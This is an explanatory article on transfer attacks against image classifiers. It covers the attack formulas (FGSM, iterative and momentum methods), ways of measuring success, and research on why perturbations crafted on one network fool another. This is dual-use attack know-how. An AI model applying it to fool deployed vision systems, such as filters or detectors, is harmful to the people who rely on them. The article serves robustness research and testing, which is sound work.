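# Transfer attacks on image classifiers: gradient stabilisation, input augmentation and the number of iterations

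## What is a transfer attack, and how is its success measured?

A transfer attack is a way to make an image classifier give a wrong answer without access to its internals. The attacker uses a second classifier, called the surrogate, whose weights are available, to calculate a change to a photograph that is small enough that a person would still name the same object. The attacker then submits the altered photograph to the original classifier, called the target, which often gets it wrong too. Researchers use transfer attacks mostly to test robustness, since a classifier can fail this test even if its owner keeps the weights secret.

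### The loss and its gradient

An image classifier takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each class. For ImageNet, the photograph collection used in most of this research, it outputs 1,000 probabilities. The last layer computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

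The cross-entropy loss measures how badly this list fits the truth. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write it as the negative log-probability of the true class:

$$J(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the image and $y$ its true label. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1; at 0.01 it is 4.6. As long as the loss stays below 0.69 the true class holds more than half the probability, so the label cannot be wrong.

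Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and calculates how the loss responds to the pixels. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ holds one number for each pixel value. That number is positive if raising the value would raise the loss, negative if lowering the value would raise it, and larger in magnitude where the loss is more sensitive. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 such values, three per pixel, and one backward pass through the network gives the gradient for all of them.

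### One step and many steps

The attacker wants the loss to be high and the image to look the same. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, state the problem as

$$\max_{x'} J(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget ε therefore limits each value's change separately, and all 150,528 values may change by ε.

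The simplest attack on this problem is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Using the sign of the gradient gives approximately the largest increase in loss that the limit ε allows. For a small change δ, the loss rises by roughly the sum of $g_i \delta_i$ over all pixels, where $g_i$ is the gradient at pixel $i$. Each $\delta_i$ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε, and the sum is largest when each one equals ε times the sign of $g_i$. A pixel with almost no influence on the loss therefore moves as far as the most influential one. Goodfellow and colleagues calculated that in a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$, this shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. Because the shift grows with the number of inputs while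 ε stays fixed, changes too small to notice can add up to a different answer.

That argument is only as good as the straight-line approximation, and a network's loss surface bends. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. They called this the basic iterative method; most of the transfer literature calls it I-FGSM:

$$x'_0 = x, \qquad x'_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_t, y))\}$$

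Here α is the step size. The clipping function moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value, which enforces both the budget and the valid pixel range. On the usual 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 16, a value that started at 100 may end anywhere from 84 to 116, and one that started at 250 anywhere from 234 to 255. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same method. Many implementations of PGD start from a random point within the budget rather than from the original image, but Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, use the name for the update above, without a random start.

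The usual setting is ε = 16/255, α = 1.6/255 and 10 iterations, for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. On the 0 to 255 scale, that is a budget of 16 levels and a step of 1.6. Ten steps of 1.6 make exactly 16, so a pixel reaches its limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction. One step in the opposite direction leaves it 12.8 levels from its original value, and three leave it 6.4 levels away. If each step were equally likely to be positive or negative, one pixel in 512 would reach the limit and the average pixel would finish about 4 levels from where it began. FGSM moves practically every pixel the full 16 levels in one step, so two attacks with the same nominal budget can change an image by very different amounts.

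Dong and colleagues set the step size α to the budget ε divided by the number of iterations, which keeps the image within the budget without clipping it to that budget. Kurakin and colleagues instead used steps of one intensity level and, for a budget of 16 levels, twenty iterations, so a pixel could take two early steps in the wrong direction and still reach the edge of the budget. They kept the budget to 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

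Everything so far describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack seeks a particular wrong label $y^*$. The attacker uses the same formula, but computes the loss for $y^*$ and steps down the gradient instead of up.

$$x'_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_t - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x'_t, y^*))\}$$

Targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones, although the notation for the two is similar. Kurakin and colleagues point out that ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

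### What the attacker needs from the target

All these formulas use the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the target and runs the method on it directly. Without the weights, an attacker can repeatedly query the target with slightly different images and estimate a direction for the perturbation from the replies, which may be full scores or only labels. Alternatively, the attacker can compute the gradient on a surrogate model.

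A transfer attack computes the loss, the gradient and every intermediate image using a surrogate, a network on the attacker's own machine. The target receives only the finished image, so, as Zhao and colleagues note, its operator has no run of failed attempts to flag. The drawback is that the attacker optimises the image against the surrogate instead of the target. A higher loss on the surrogate does not guarantee that even the surrogate will misclassify the image, and an error on a target with different weights is even less certain.

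An attacker who has no contact with the target can still know something about it. In the standard experiments, the surrogate and the target have learned the same 1,000 classes from the same ImageNet photographs and differ mainly in architecture. Zhao and colleagues say that researchers have rarely tested transfer between networks trained on different datasets.

### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

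Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported transfer in the same paper that introduced adversarial examples, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest alteration that would change a network's answer on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and then tried the altered digits on other networks. In one experiment, they split the training data into two halves and altered digits to fool a network trained on one half. These digits caused 26.2% errors on a differently shaped network trained on the same half, and 5.9% on a network trained on the other half. The 5.9% is a small but real effect, since random noise of similar size caused about 2.5% errors, barely above the 2.1% on clean digits. When they enlarged the alterations by roughly half, the two error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while the rate for noise stayed below 3%.

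Goodfellow and colleagues followed in 2014 with FGSM and an early explanation of why the errors carry over. Two papers of 2016 turned transfer into a method of attack. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) queried a hosted classifier for labels and trained their own surrogate on them. The hosted classifier then misclassified 84.24% of the images they made with the surrogate. This attack is a hybrid, because it uses queries to train the surrogate and then relies on transfer. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) showed that neither the surrogate nor the target has to be a neural network. In one test, a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the digits altered to mislead a logistic regression. The budget there was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, about four times today's usual one, which is easier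 to justify for black-and-white digits than for photographs.

It was still unclear whether these findings would hold for large networks and photographs. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested five ImageNet networks against one another on 100 images. With a single surrogate and many optimisation steps, untargeted attacks succeeded on the other networks 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted success never exceeded 4%. Because of this gap, the two kinds of attack have separate literatures. However, the untargeted attacks distorted the images more than the current standard allows. Their root mean square distortion over all pixels was about 23 levels, whereas the current standard limits the change in any pixel to 16 levels, so the root mean square cannot exceed 16.

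A handful of ImageNet networks recur in the later work:

- ResNet50, the most common surrogate, is a 50-layer convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) with skip connections that add the input of each block of layers to its output.
- VGG-16 and VGG-19 are older convolutional networks, plain stacks of 16 or 19 layers with no such shortcuts.
- DenseNet121 passes the output of each layer to all the later layers in the same block.
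- Inception-v3 applies filters of several sizes side by side, and takes images of 299 × 299 pixels where the others here usually take 224 × 224.
- Vision transformers (ViT) cut the image into square patches and relate the patches to one another by a mechanism called attention, with little or no use of convolution.

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) benchmark more than a hundred attacks using a setup that is now typical. They alter 1,000 ImageNet-style images on ResNet50 with the budget, step size and ten iterations given above (300 iterations for targeted attacks), then test the altered images on seven other networks and five defences.

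### Which images count

Transfer success is a percentage, and papers differ on what it is a percentage of. Wang and colleagues divide the number of altered images that the target misclassifies by the number of all altered images:

$$\text{success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[f(x'_i) \ne y_i]$$

where $f$ is the target and the bracket contributes 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The weakness is easy to spot. If the target was already wrong about the clean photograph, the attack gets credit for it.

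One way to keep existing errors out of the success rate is to select the images beforehand. Liu and colleagues kept only images that all five of their networks classified correctly. Zhao and colleagues selected 5,000 images in the same way using four convolutional networks, but they also attacked networks that they had not used in the selection. Of these, a vision transformer classifies 94.7% of the clean images correctly, and one adversarially trained network (trained on images altered by an attack) only 77.8%. The adversarially trained network therefore misclassifies 22.2% of the images before any attack, and the reported success rate of a plain PGD attack from ResNet50 is 22.1%. The attack caused no net increase in errors, but without the clean accuracy it would appear to work on more than one image in five. For the vision transformer, the reported rate is 21.2%. If the images it misclassified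 beforehand stayed misclassified, the attack changed the outcome on about 17% of those it had classified correctly.

The cleaner fix is to count, for each target, only the images that target classified correctly before the attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) does this because detectors differ in their accuracy on unmodified images. The drawback is that each target is then tested on a different set of images, and a weak target may be left with only the easy ones.

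Another convention measures success only on the altered images that fool the surrogate. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define the fooling rate as $Q/P$, where $P$ is the number of altered images that fool the surrogate and $Q$ is the number of those that also fool the target. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) likewise defines transfer as a conditional probability, because a joint probability would also depend on the accuracy of both networks and the strength of the attack on the surrogate.

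How much the choice of measure matters depends on the attack, as figures from Wang and colleagues show. Their I-FGSM images fool the ResNet50 surrogate 99.6% of the time and VGG-16 36.5% of the time. Nearly every image qualifies for $P$, so the fooling rate must lie between 36.2% and 36.6%, and the choice hardly matters. Their FGSM images fool ResNet50 only 49.2% of the time and VGG-16 54.6%, so they fool the target more often than the surrogate. Of the 492 images that fool ResNet50, anywhere from 38 to all 492 might also fool VGG-16. The fooling rate could therefore be anywhere from about 8% to 100%, and the published totals are not enough to narrow that range. A comparison between one-step and iterative attacks may come out differently under the two measures, even for the same images.

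Two other measures are sometimes used. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow define transfer as any change in the target's answer, which requires no true labels but also counts changes that correct a mistake. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports the success rate over all images, then divides it by the success rate of a full-access attack on the same target. If a target is fooled by 20% of transferred images and 40% of images made on itself, the score is 0.5. This ratio helps distinguish poor transfer from a target that is hard to fool with any attack, but it does not give the share of images misclassified.

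## Why does an image altered to fool one network fool another?

An altered image transfers when the pixel changes that raise the surrogate's loss also raise the target's loss enough to change its prediction. Two classifiers that take three-pixel images are enough to show the arithmetic.

Each classifier multiplies the pixel values by its weights and adds up the results. A positive score means the right class and a negative score the wrong one. The surrogate's weights are (2, −1, 0.5), the target's are (1.5, −0.5, −0.5), and ε is 0.1. To lower the surrogate's score as far as the budget allows, the attacker moves each pixel by 0.1 against the sign of its surrogate weight, which gives the change (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1). The scores then move by

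$$\text{surrogate:}\quad 2(-0.1) - 1(0.1) + 0.5(-0.1) = -0.35$$

$$\text{target:}\quad 1.5(-0.1) - 0.5(0.1) - 0.5(-0.1) = -0.15$$

The first two pixels lower both scores. The third raises the target's score, because the two weights there have opposite signs.

A fall of 0.15 fools the target only if its margin, meaning how far its score was above zero before the attack, was less than 0.15. An attacker who knew the target's weights could have lowered the score by 0.25.

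| Target's score before | After the transferred change | After a direct attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.05 (wrong) | −0.15 (wrong) |
| 0.2 | 0.05 (right) | −0.05 (wrong) |
| 0.3 | 0.15 (right) | 0.05 (right) |

When the score starts at 0.2, the transfer attack fails only because the surrogate's weights differ from the target's, but when it starts at 0.3, no change within the budget works. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the sign step that exactly reverses a linear classifier's score. Half that step reaches the decision boundary, so the smallest successful budget for a direct attack is just over the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For a score of 0.2, a direct attack needs just over 0.08 per pixel, while the transferred change would need just over 0.133.

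With 150,528 pixel values instead of three, an altered image can fool both networks even if the signs of their weights match only slightly more than half the time. Suppose that all the weights have the same size and that the signs match for 55% of the values. The changes to the other 45% cancel most of the effect, leaving the equivalent of 10%, or about 15,000 values, to lower the target's score. The score falls by a tenth of what a direct attack would achieve, which is enough to change the classification if the margin is small.

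### Gradient size, alignment and variance

Real networks are not linear, but a small enough change makes them approximately so. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, use this to put transfer into a formula. They define transfer as the loss that the target reaches on the altered image. If $g_s$ and $g_t$ are the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss at the original image, and $\hat\delta$ is the change calculated on the surrogate, the target's loss rises by approximately

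$$\Delta \ell \approx \hat\delta^{\top} g_t$$

The algebra is simplest with an L2 budget, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes instead of limiting each pixel separately. The attacker's best change is then a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient, $\hat\delta = \epsilon\, g_s / \|g_s\|_2$, and substituting it gives

$$\Delta \ell \approx \epsilon \, \|g_t\|_2 \cos\theta$$

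where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the target's gradient determines how much damage any attack of this budget can do, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The cosine, which Demontis and colleagues call gradient alignment, is the share of that damage that survives the transfer. It equals 1 if the surrogate's gradient points the same way as the target's, and 0 if the two are perpendicular.

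In the three-pixel example the cosine is 0.86, but under the per-pixel budget the transferred change has only 0.15/0.25 = 60% of the effect of a direct one. The two networks' weights have opposite signs at the third pixel, and the sign step moves that pixel as far as the first, even though its surrogate weight is only a quarter as large. Gu and colleagues describe a measure from Liang and colleagues (2021) that computes a similar ratio without the linear approximation. It compares how far the target's output moves under a perturbation computed on the surrogate with how far it moves under one computed on the target itself.

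Demontis and colleagues add a factor that does not appear in the formula, the variance of the surrogate's loss. They retrain the surrogate on different samples of the same kind of data and measure how much its loss at a given point changes. If it changes a lot, a maximum that the attack finds may exist only in that one trained network. (Noise in the local gradient and the sharpness of the maximum are related problems, and gradient stabilisation tries to reduce both.)

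They tested this on small models. One task was to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, for which they used support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, and neural networks with two hidden layers of 50 units. They trained two versions of each, one with weak and one with strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. The surrogate and the target learned from separate sets of 5,900 digits.

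For each type of model, the strongly regularised version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under direct attack. It was also the better surrogate, even with only a fifth of the training digits. Gradient alignment correlated with the ratio of the target's error under transferred attacks to its error under direct ones, as the formula predicts. The main findings held on a second task, detecting Android malware, where the attack could add at most 30 features to an app.

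The formula does not cover random forests, which have no gradient to align with because they classify by long series of yes-or-no thresholds, but the altered digits fooled them too. In one tree, a digit counted as an 8 if a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. The forests were much harder to fool on the malware task, where the attack changes only a few features.

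These are all two-class problems, far smaller than ImageNet. Gradient size and loss variance are also comparable only between models of the same type. An attacker cannot calculate the alignment in practice, since that requires the target's gradient. The bigger gap is that the formula explains transfer by aligned gradients but does not explain why two separately trained networks should have them.

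### Near-linear networks and shared directions

The oldest answer, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that networks are nearly linear. They use components such as rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. The three-pixel arithmetic therefore applies to them approximately. The fast gradient sign method also tested this idea, because it takes a single straight step, which should often fail if the loss surface is strongly curved. When the method could change each pixel by up to 0.25 on a 0 to 1 scale, a simple linear classifier misclassified 99.9% of the altered MNIST digits and a deeper network misclassified 89.4%.

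*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, summarises the argument that linearity explains transfer. Adversarial examples fill a continuous stretch along the direction of the gradient's sign instead of isolated pockets, so the direction matters more than the exact end point. Different networks trained for one task learn similar functions, so a direction that works against one also works against another. The argument depends mostly on this similarity between networks, which does not follow from linearity, because two perfectly linear classifiers can have quite different weights.

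In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how much the directions that fool one network overlap with those that fool another. They searched for as many mutually perpendicular directions as possible that each raise the loss by a required amount. If each direction must achieve at least a fraction α of the increase from the full gradient step, there can be at most $1/\alpha^2$ of them. For example, if a fifth of the full increase is enough to cause an error, the maximum is 25.

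On MNIST they used an L2 budget of 5, which works out at a typical change of 0.18 per pixel.

| Networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Of these, directions that fool the target | Random mixtures that fool surrogate / target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% / 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% / 63% |

The numbers of directions are averages per digit. The fully connected networks share a large region of inputs that they misclassify, and an attack that produces almost any input in that region will transfer. The convolutional pair shares far fewer directions, so the larger numbers may not hold for photographs.

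Tramèr and colleagues also measured the distance from a digit to each model's decision boundary. One neural network's boundary lay 1.64 away on average in the adversarial direction, and a second network's boundary differed by only 0.32. A step just long enough to fool the first network may not reach the second's boundary, but a step of 5 crosses both. Most pairs of models showed the same pattern. The clearest exception was when the surrogate was a support vector machine, which had much larger gaps between its boundary and those of other models in the adversarial direction.

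In another experiment, they used no surrogate. To attack models that tell 3s from 7s, they calculated the average 3 and the average 7 and shifted each digit along the difference, towards the other class. A person could still read the digits, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. So a direction calculated from the data alone can lower the accuracy of several kinds of model.

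They also made transfer fail. They added a signal to the two centre pixels of each digit, with the same sign in both pixels for 7s and opposite signs for 3s. A linear model cannot use this signal, because neither pixel alone distinguishes the digits, but a quadratic model can multiply the two and classify perfectly. On the original digits, attacks had transferred between these models more than 60% of the time. After the change, both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other. Being accurate and vulnerable is therefore not enough for attacks to transfer between models, which must also depend on the same features of the image.

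### Predictive but brittle features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that photographs contain patterns that really do predict the class but that a tiny change can reverse. Networks use them because training rewards accuracy and nothing else. Formally, with two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed change:

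$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the measurements in each class follow a bell curve. Suppose that one measurement averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, and a second averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second predicts the class better, at 98% accuracy against 84%, even though its averages are ten times smaller. If the two vary independently, the best classifier weights each by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 40. A typical member of the positive class then scores 1 + 4 = 5. Lowering both measurements by 0.2 reduces the score by 8.2, to −3.2, so the classifier picks the wrong class, although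 the measurement a person would notice has barely changed. Any classifier that does this task well will have learned roughly the same weights, so the same shift will fool it too.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features exist in real photographs. They took training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and picked a wrong class for each. They altered each image slightly until a standard network assigned it to the wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting photographs look mislabelled, such as a dog labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

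| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, every dog might be relabelled as a cat, so a network that learned the visible shapes would systematically give wrong answers on the test. The network still got 43.7% right, whereas guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. Only the perturbations in the training images could have taught it the correct classes, so the perturbations added to the dogs must contain patterns that also occur in real cats.

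If the patterns belong to the data, separately trained networks will tend to learn the same ones, and reversing those patterns will fool all of these networks. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made the relabelled set with a ResNet50 and trained five architectures on it. When the same architectures were trained normally, ResNet50's adversarial examples most often fooled the ones that had learned most from the relabelled set. Five architectures are few, and one that resembles ResNet50 might score high on both measures for other reasons, but the result still supports the explanation because the prediction could easily have failed.

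Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that all adversarial examples work this way. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations designed not to transfer and found that a network could not learn the classes from them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call such cases adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular set of weights. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and count a perturbation as a bug if it hardly changes the copies' combined output.

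On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of successful attacks with very small budgets were bugs. With larger budgets, most perturbations also shifted the other copies. Since this method uses transfer to decide what counts as a data feature, it cannot show by itself that data features cause transfer. As an independent check, Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered images, as in training. Ordinary attack images kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Images built not to transfer kept it 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them returned to the correct label. The non-transferring perturbations are therefore more fragile than real features of the data should be.

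Another part of the original evidence has held up less well. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that contained mainly robust features, and ordinary training on it gave networks some resistance to attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this with a budget of 8/255, accuracy under attack was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that brittle features had remained in the supposedly robust images. This weakens the claim that anyone has cleanly separated the two kinds of feature, but it does not affect the relabelling result. (*Defense That Attacks* is a related case: *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes the strong transfer from adversarially trained surrogates to their reliance on more general features.)

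### Features packed into too few dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues attribute the weakness to the data, whereas *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to how a network stores what it has learned. The second paper uses "feature" in a different sense, to mean a concept that the network represents as a direction in its activations (the list of numbers that a layer outputs). Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, a ResNet18 for ImageNet calculates 1,000 class scores from 512 numbers.

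At most 512 directions in such a layer can be perpendicular to one another, so some of the features have to overlap. If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and strength $a_i$, measuring feature $j$ gives

$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(v_j^{\top} v_i)$$

where $h$ is the layer's output and each direction has length 1. The sum is interference from the other features. In ordinary images few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many unrelated features slightly, in a combination that no natural image contains, and the interference adds up.

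Stevinson and colleagues studied this in an artificial task where they could control the packing. Each input was a list of numbers, each number counted as evidence for one class, and the right answer was the class with the largest total. They could recalculate the right answer after any perturbation to check that the attack had fooled the network without changing the true class. The network was linear and compressed the input into a layer with fewer dimensions than classes, such as seven classes in two dimensions, which can be pictured as seven arrows on a sheet of paper.

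In this network the most efficient L2 attack from class $j$ to class $k$ has a simple form. If $W_e$ is the matrix that maps the input to the narrow layer, and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the directions that produce the two class scores, then

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

PGD's perturbations closely matched this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network could keep them all perpendicular, and none of the 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

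Transfer then depends on whether two networks arrange their feature directions in the same way. A network performs better when features that often occur together don't interfere with each other, so correlations in the training data restrict the arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues compared 45 pairs of networks for each of three kinds of data. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights.

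| Correlations in the data | Arrangement of the classes | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Arbitrary, different in each network | 5% (±5) |
| Classes occur in pairs | Each pair perpendicular, the rest free | 33% (±18) |
| Classes form a ring, neighbours occur together | Order around the ring fixed | 98% (±11) |

When only the correlations changed, and the task, architecture and attack stayed the same, the attack went from almost never transferring to almost always transferring. This is the most direct manipulation of transfer in any of these studies.

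Stevinson and colleagues tested the theory on image classifiers by training vision transformers with a narrow layer before the final one and checking whether overlaps between the class directions predicted the effects of attacks. For instance, they checked whether an attack that changed the classification from truck to car also pushed the scores for horse and ship in the predicted directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and attack was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional version, where the theory fit better, was also the less accurate classifier, with 58.7% of clean images classified correctly against 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one.

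More normal networks, with no narrow layer, provide some support. In these, heavier weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small) reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. The overlaps between classes were also very similar in networks with different starting weights, as they would have to be for attacks to transfer this way. However, the transfer percentages come only from the artificial task, and Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

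They suggest that standard regularisation may create vulnerabilities. This can be consistent with Demontis and colleagues' finding that regularisation made their digit classifiers harder to fool, because the weight-decay experiment measured how closely attacks follow the predicted pattern, not how often they succeed. A network could have smaller gradients that follow the pattern more closely.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that superposition may be the primary cause. In small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them, more superposition generally increased vulnerability, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet18, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition. They measured superposition indirectly by training a sparse autoencoder,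 a second network that tries to split activations into separate features, and treating a lower reconstruction error as a sign of less superposition. The error was lower for adversarially trained networks. PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many of these features in the last stage as clean images did, which fits the idea that attacks work through many small overlaps. But none of these experiments measured transfer, so Gorton and Lewis have less evidence about it than Stevinson and colleagues, even though they make a larger claim.

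### The same function with different internals

In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue that an attack on a network's internal activations usually will not transfer to another network, even if transfer depends on internal arrangement. Their proof is a few lines long.

Take a network $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi$ turns the image into internal activations and $w$ turns those into a score. Build a second network by transforming the activations with any invertible matrix $Q$ and correcting for it at the output:

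$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

The two networks give the same score for every possible image, because $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel. This includes altered images:

$$\tilde w \cdot \tilde\phi(x+\delta) = w^{\top} Q\, Q^{-1} \phi(x+\delta) = w \cdot \phi(x+\delta)$$

Any attack on the pixels therefore transfers perfectly. Now add the perturbation δ to the activations instead. The first network's score changes by $w \cdot \delta$. The second one's score becomes

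$$\tilde w \cdot (\tilde\phi(x) + \delta) = w \cdot \phi(x) + w \cdot Q\delta$$

and the $Q$ in the last term has nothing to cancel it. The effect is the same only if $w \cdot Q\delta = w \cdot \delta$, which an arbitrary $Q$ will not satisfy.

If $Q$ is a random rotation, the effect on the second network is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original effect, where $H$ is the number of dimensions. For the 512 dimensions of a ResNet18, this is about 3.5%.

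Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, identical except for the random seed. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a network assign them all to another chosen class. They added the perturbation either to the pixels or to the activations at one of several layers. The pixel perturbations worked about as well, or slightly worse, on networks not used in the search. The perturbations of internal layers succeeded on the networks used in the search but rarely on others. The first layer was a partial exception, possibly because the networks have not diverged much by that point.

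The experiment used only 20 images, with perturbation budgets from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget is about four times the usual 16/255. In other experiments, attacks on internal representations did transfer between language models fine-tuned from the same starting model. The fine-tuned models' activations were almost parallel (cosine similarity above 0.9). So internal attacks can transfer if the models' internal geometry matches, as the formula implies.

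The proof also helps explain the superposition result. In the artificial task, the class scores depend only on the overlaps between the class directions. Two networks with the same overlaps therefore compute the same scores, even if one network's directions are a rotation of the other's, and pixel-level attacks must transfer between them for the reason Gupta and colleagues give. The superposition account adds a reason why separately trained networks would end up with the same function, whereas the proof assumes two networks that agree on every input. Real networks agree on most clean photographs, but that does not guarantee that they agree on altered ones.

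### Where the explanations agree and what would separate them

Many of these explanations are compatible. Near-linearity explains how thousands of tiny changes add up to a large one. Brittle features in shared data would explain why two networks are sensitive to the same changes, and superposition could partly explain how those sensitivities arise inside a network. Different pairs of networks may also be alike for different reasons. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, transfer depended more on a shared backbone (the general-purpose network a detector is built on) for one attack, and more on shared pretraining and training data for another. The study did not measure gradients, so it cannot directly link either pattern to gradient alignment.

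Ilyas and colleagues treat brittleness as a property of the feature and the allowed changes, so every network that uses the feature inherits it. Stevinson and colleagues disagree on this point. In their account, the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it separately and brittle in one where it overlaps with others. One could test this by keeping the training images fixed and varying only how tightly the network has to pack its features. If the weakness comes from the data, the same transferred images should fool loosely and tightly packed networks alike, but if it comes from the packing, the loosely packed network should resist them.

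The artificial task favoured packing, but its design made any other result unlikely. Every number in its input is genuine evidence for a class, so there are no faint, brittle patterns for a roomy network to learn. Only a test on real images can settle the question, and Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition directly in a real network. The results on narrow layers in vision transformers come closest to such a test, but they describe the structure of attacks rather than their transfer.

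A second test is to repeat the relabelling experiment with perturbations that transfer well, training a fresh network on the altered images and their new labels. If the network then failed to recognise clean images of those classes, the perturbations would have transferred without using predictive features, and the account of Ilyas and colleagues would be incomplete. So far the evidence favours their account, because networks learn from ordinary attack images, which often transfer, and fail to learn from images built not to transfer. Even if the network did recognise the clean images, that would not rule out superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that perturbations which exploit overlaps also contain combinations of useful features, so a new network would learn something from them too.

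## How does gradient stabilisation help an attack transfer?

An attack that takes ten small steps fools its surrogate far more often than one that takes a single large step, but it can fool other networks less often. Wang and colleagues found this with ResNet50 as the surrogate. The percentages below are out of all 1,000 altered images. MI is the momentum method, the oldest remedy for this weaker transfer.

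| Attack | ResNet50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM, ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| MI, ten steps | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |

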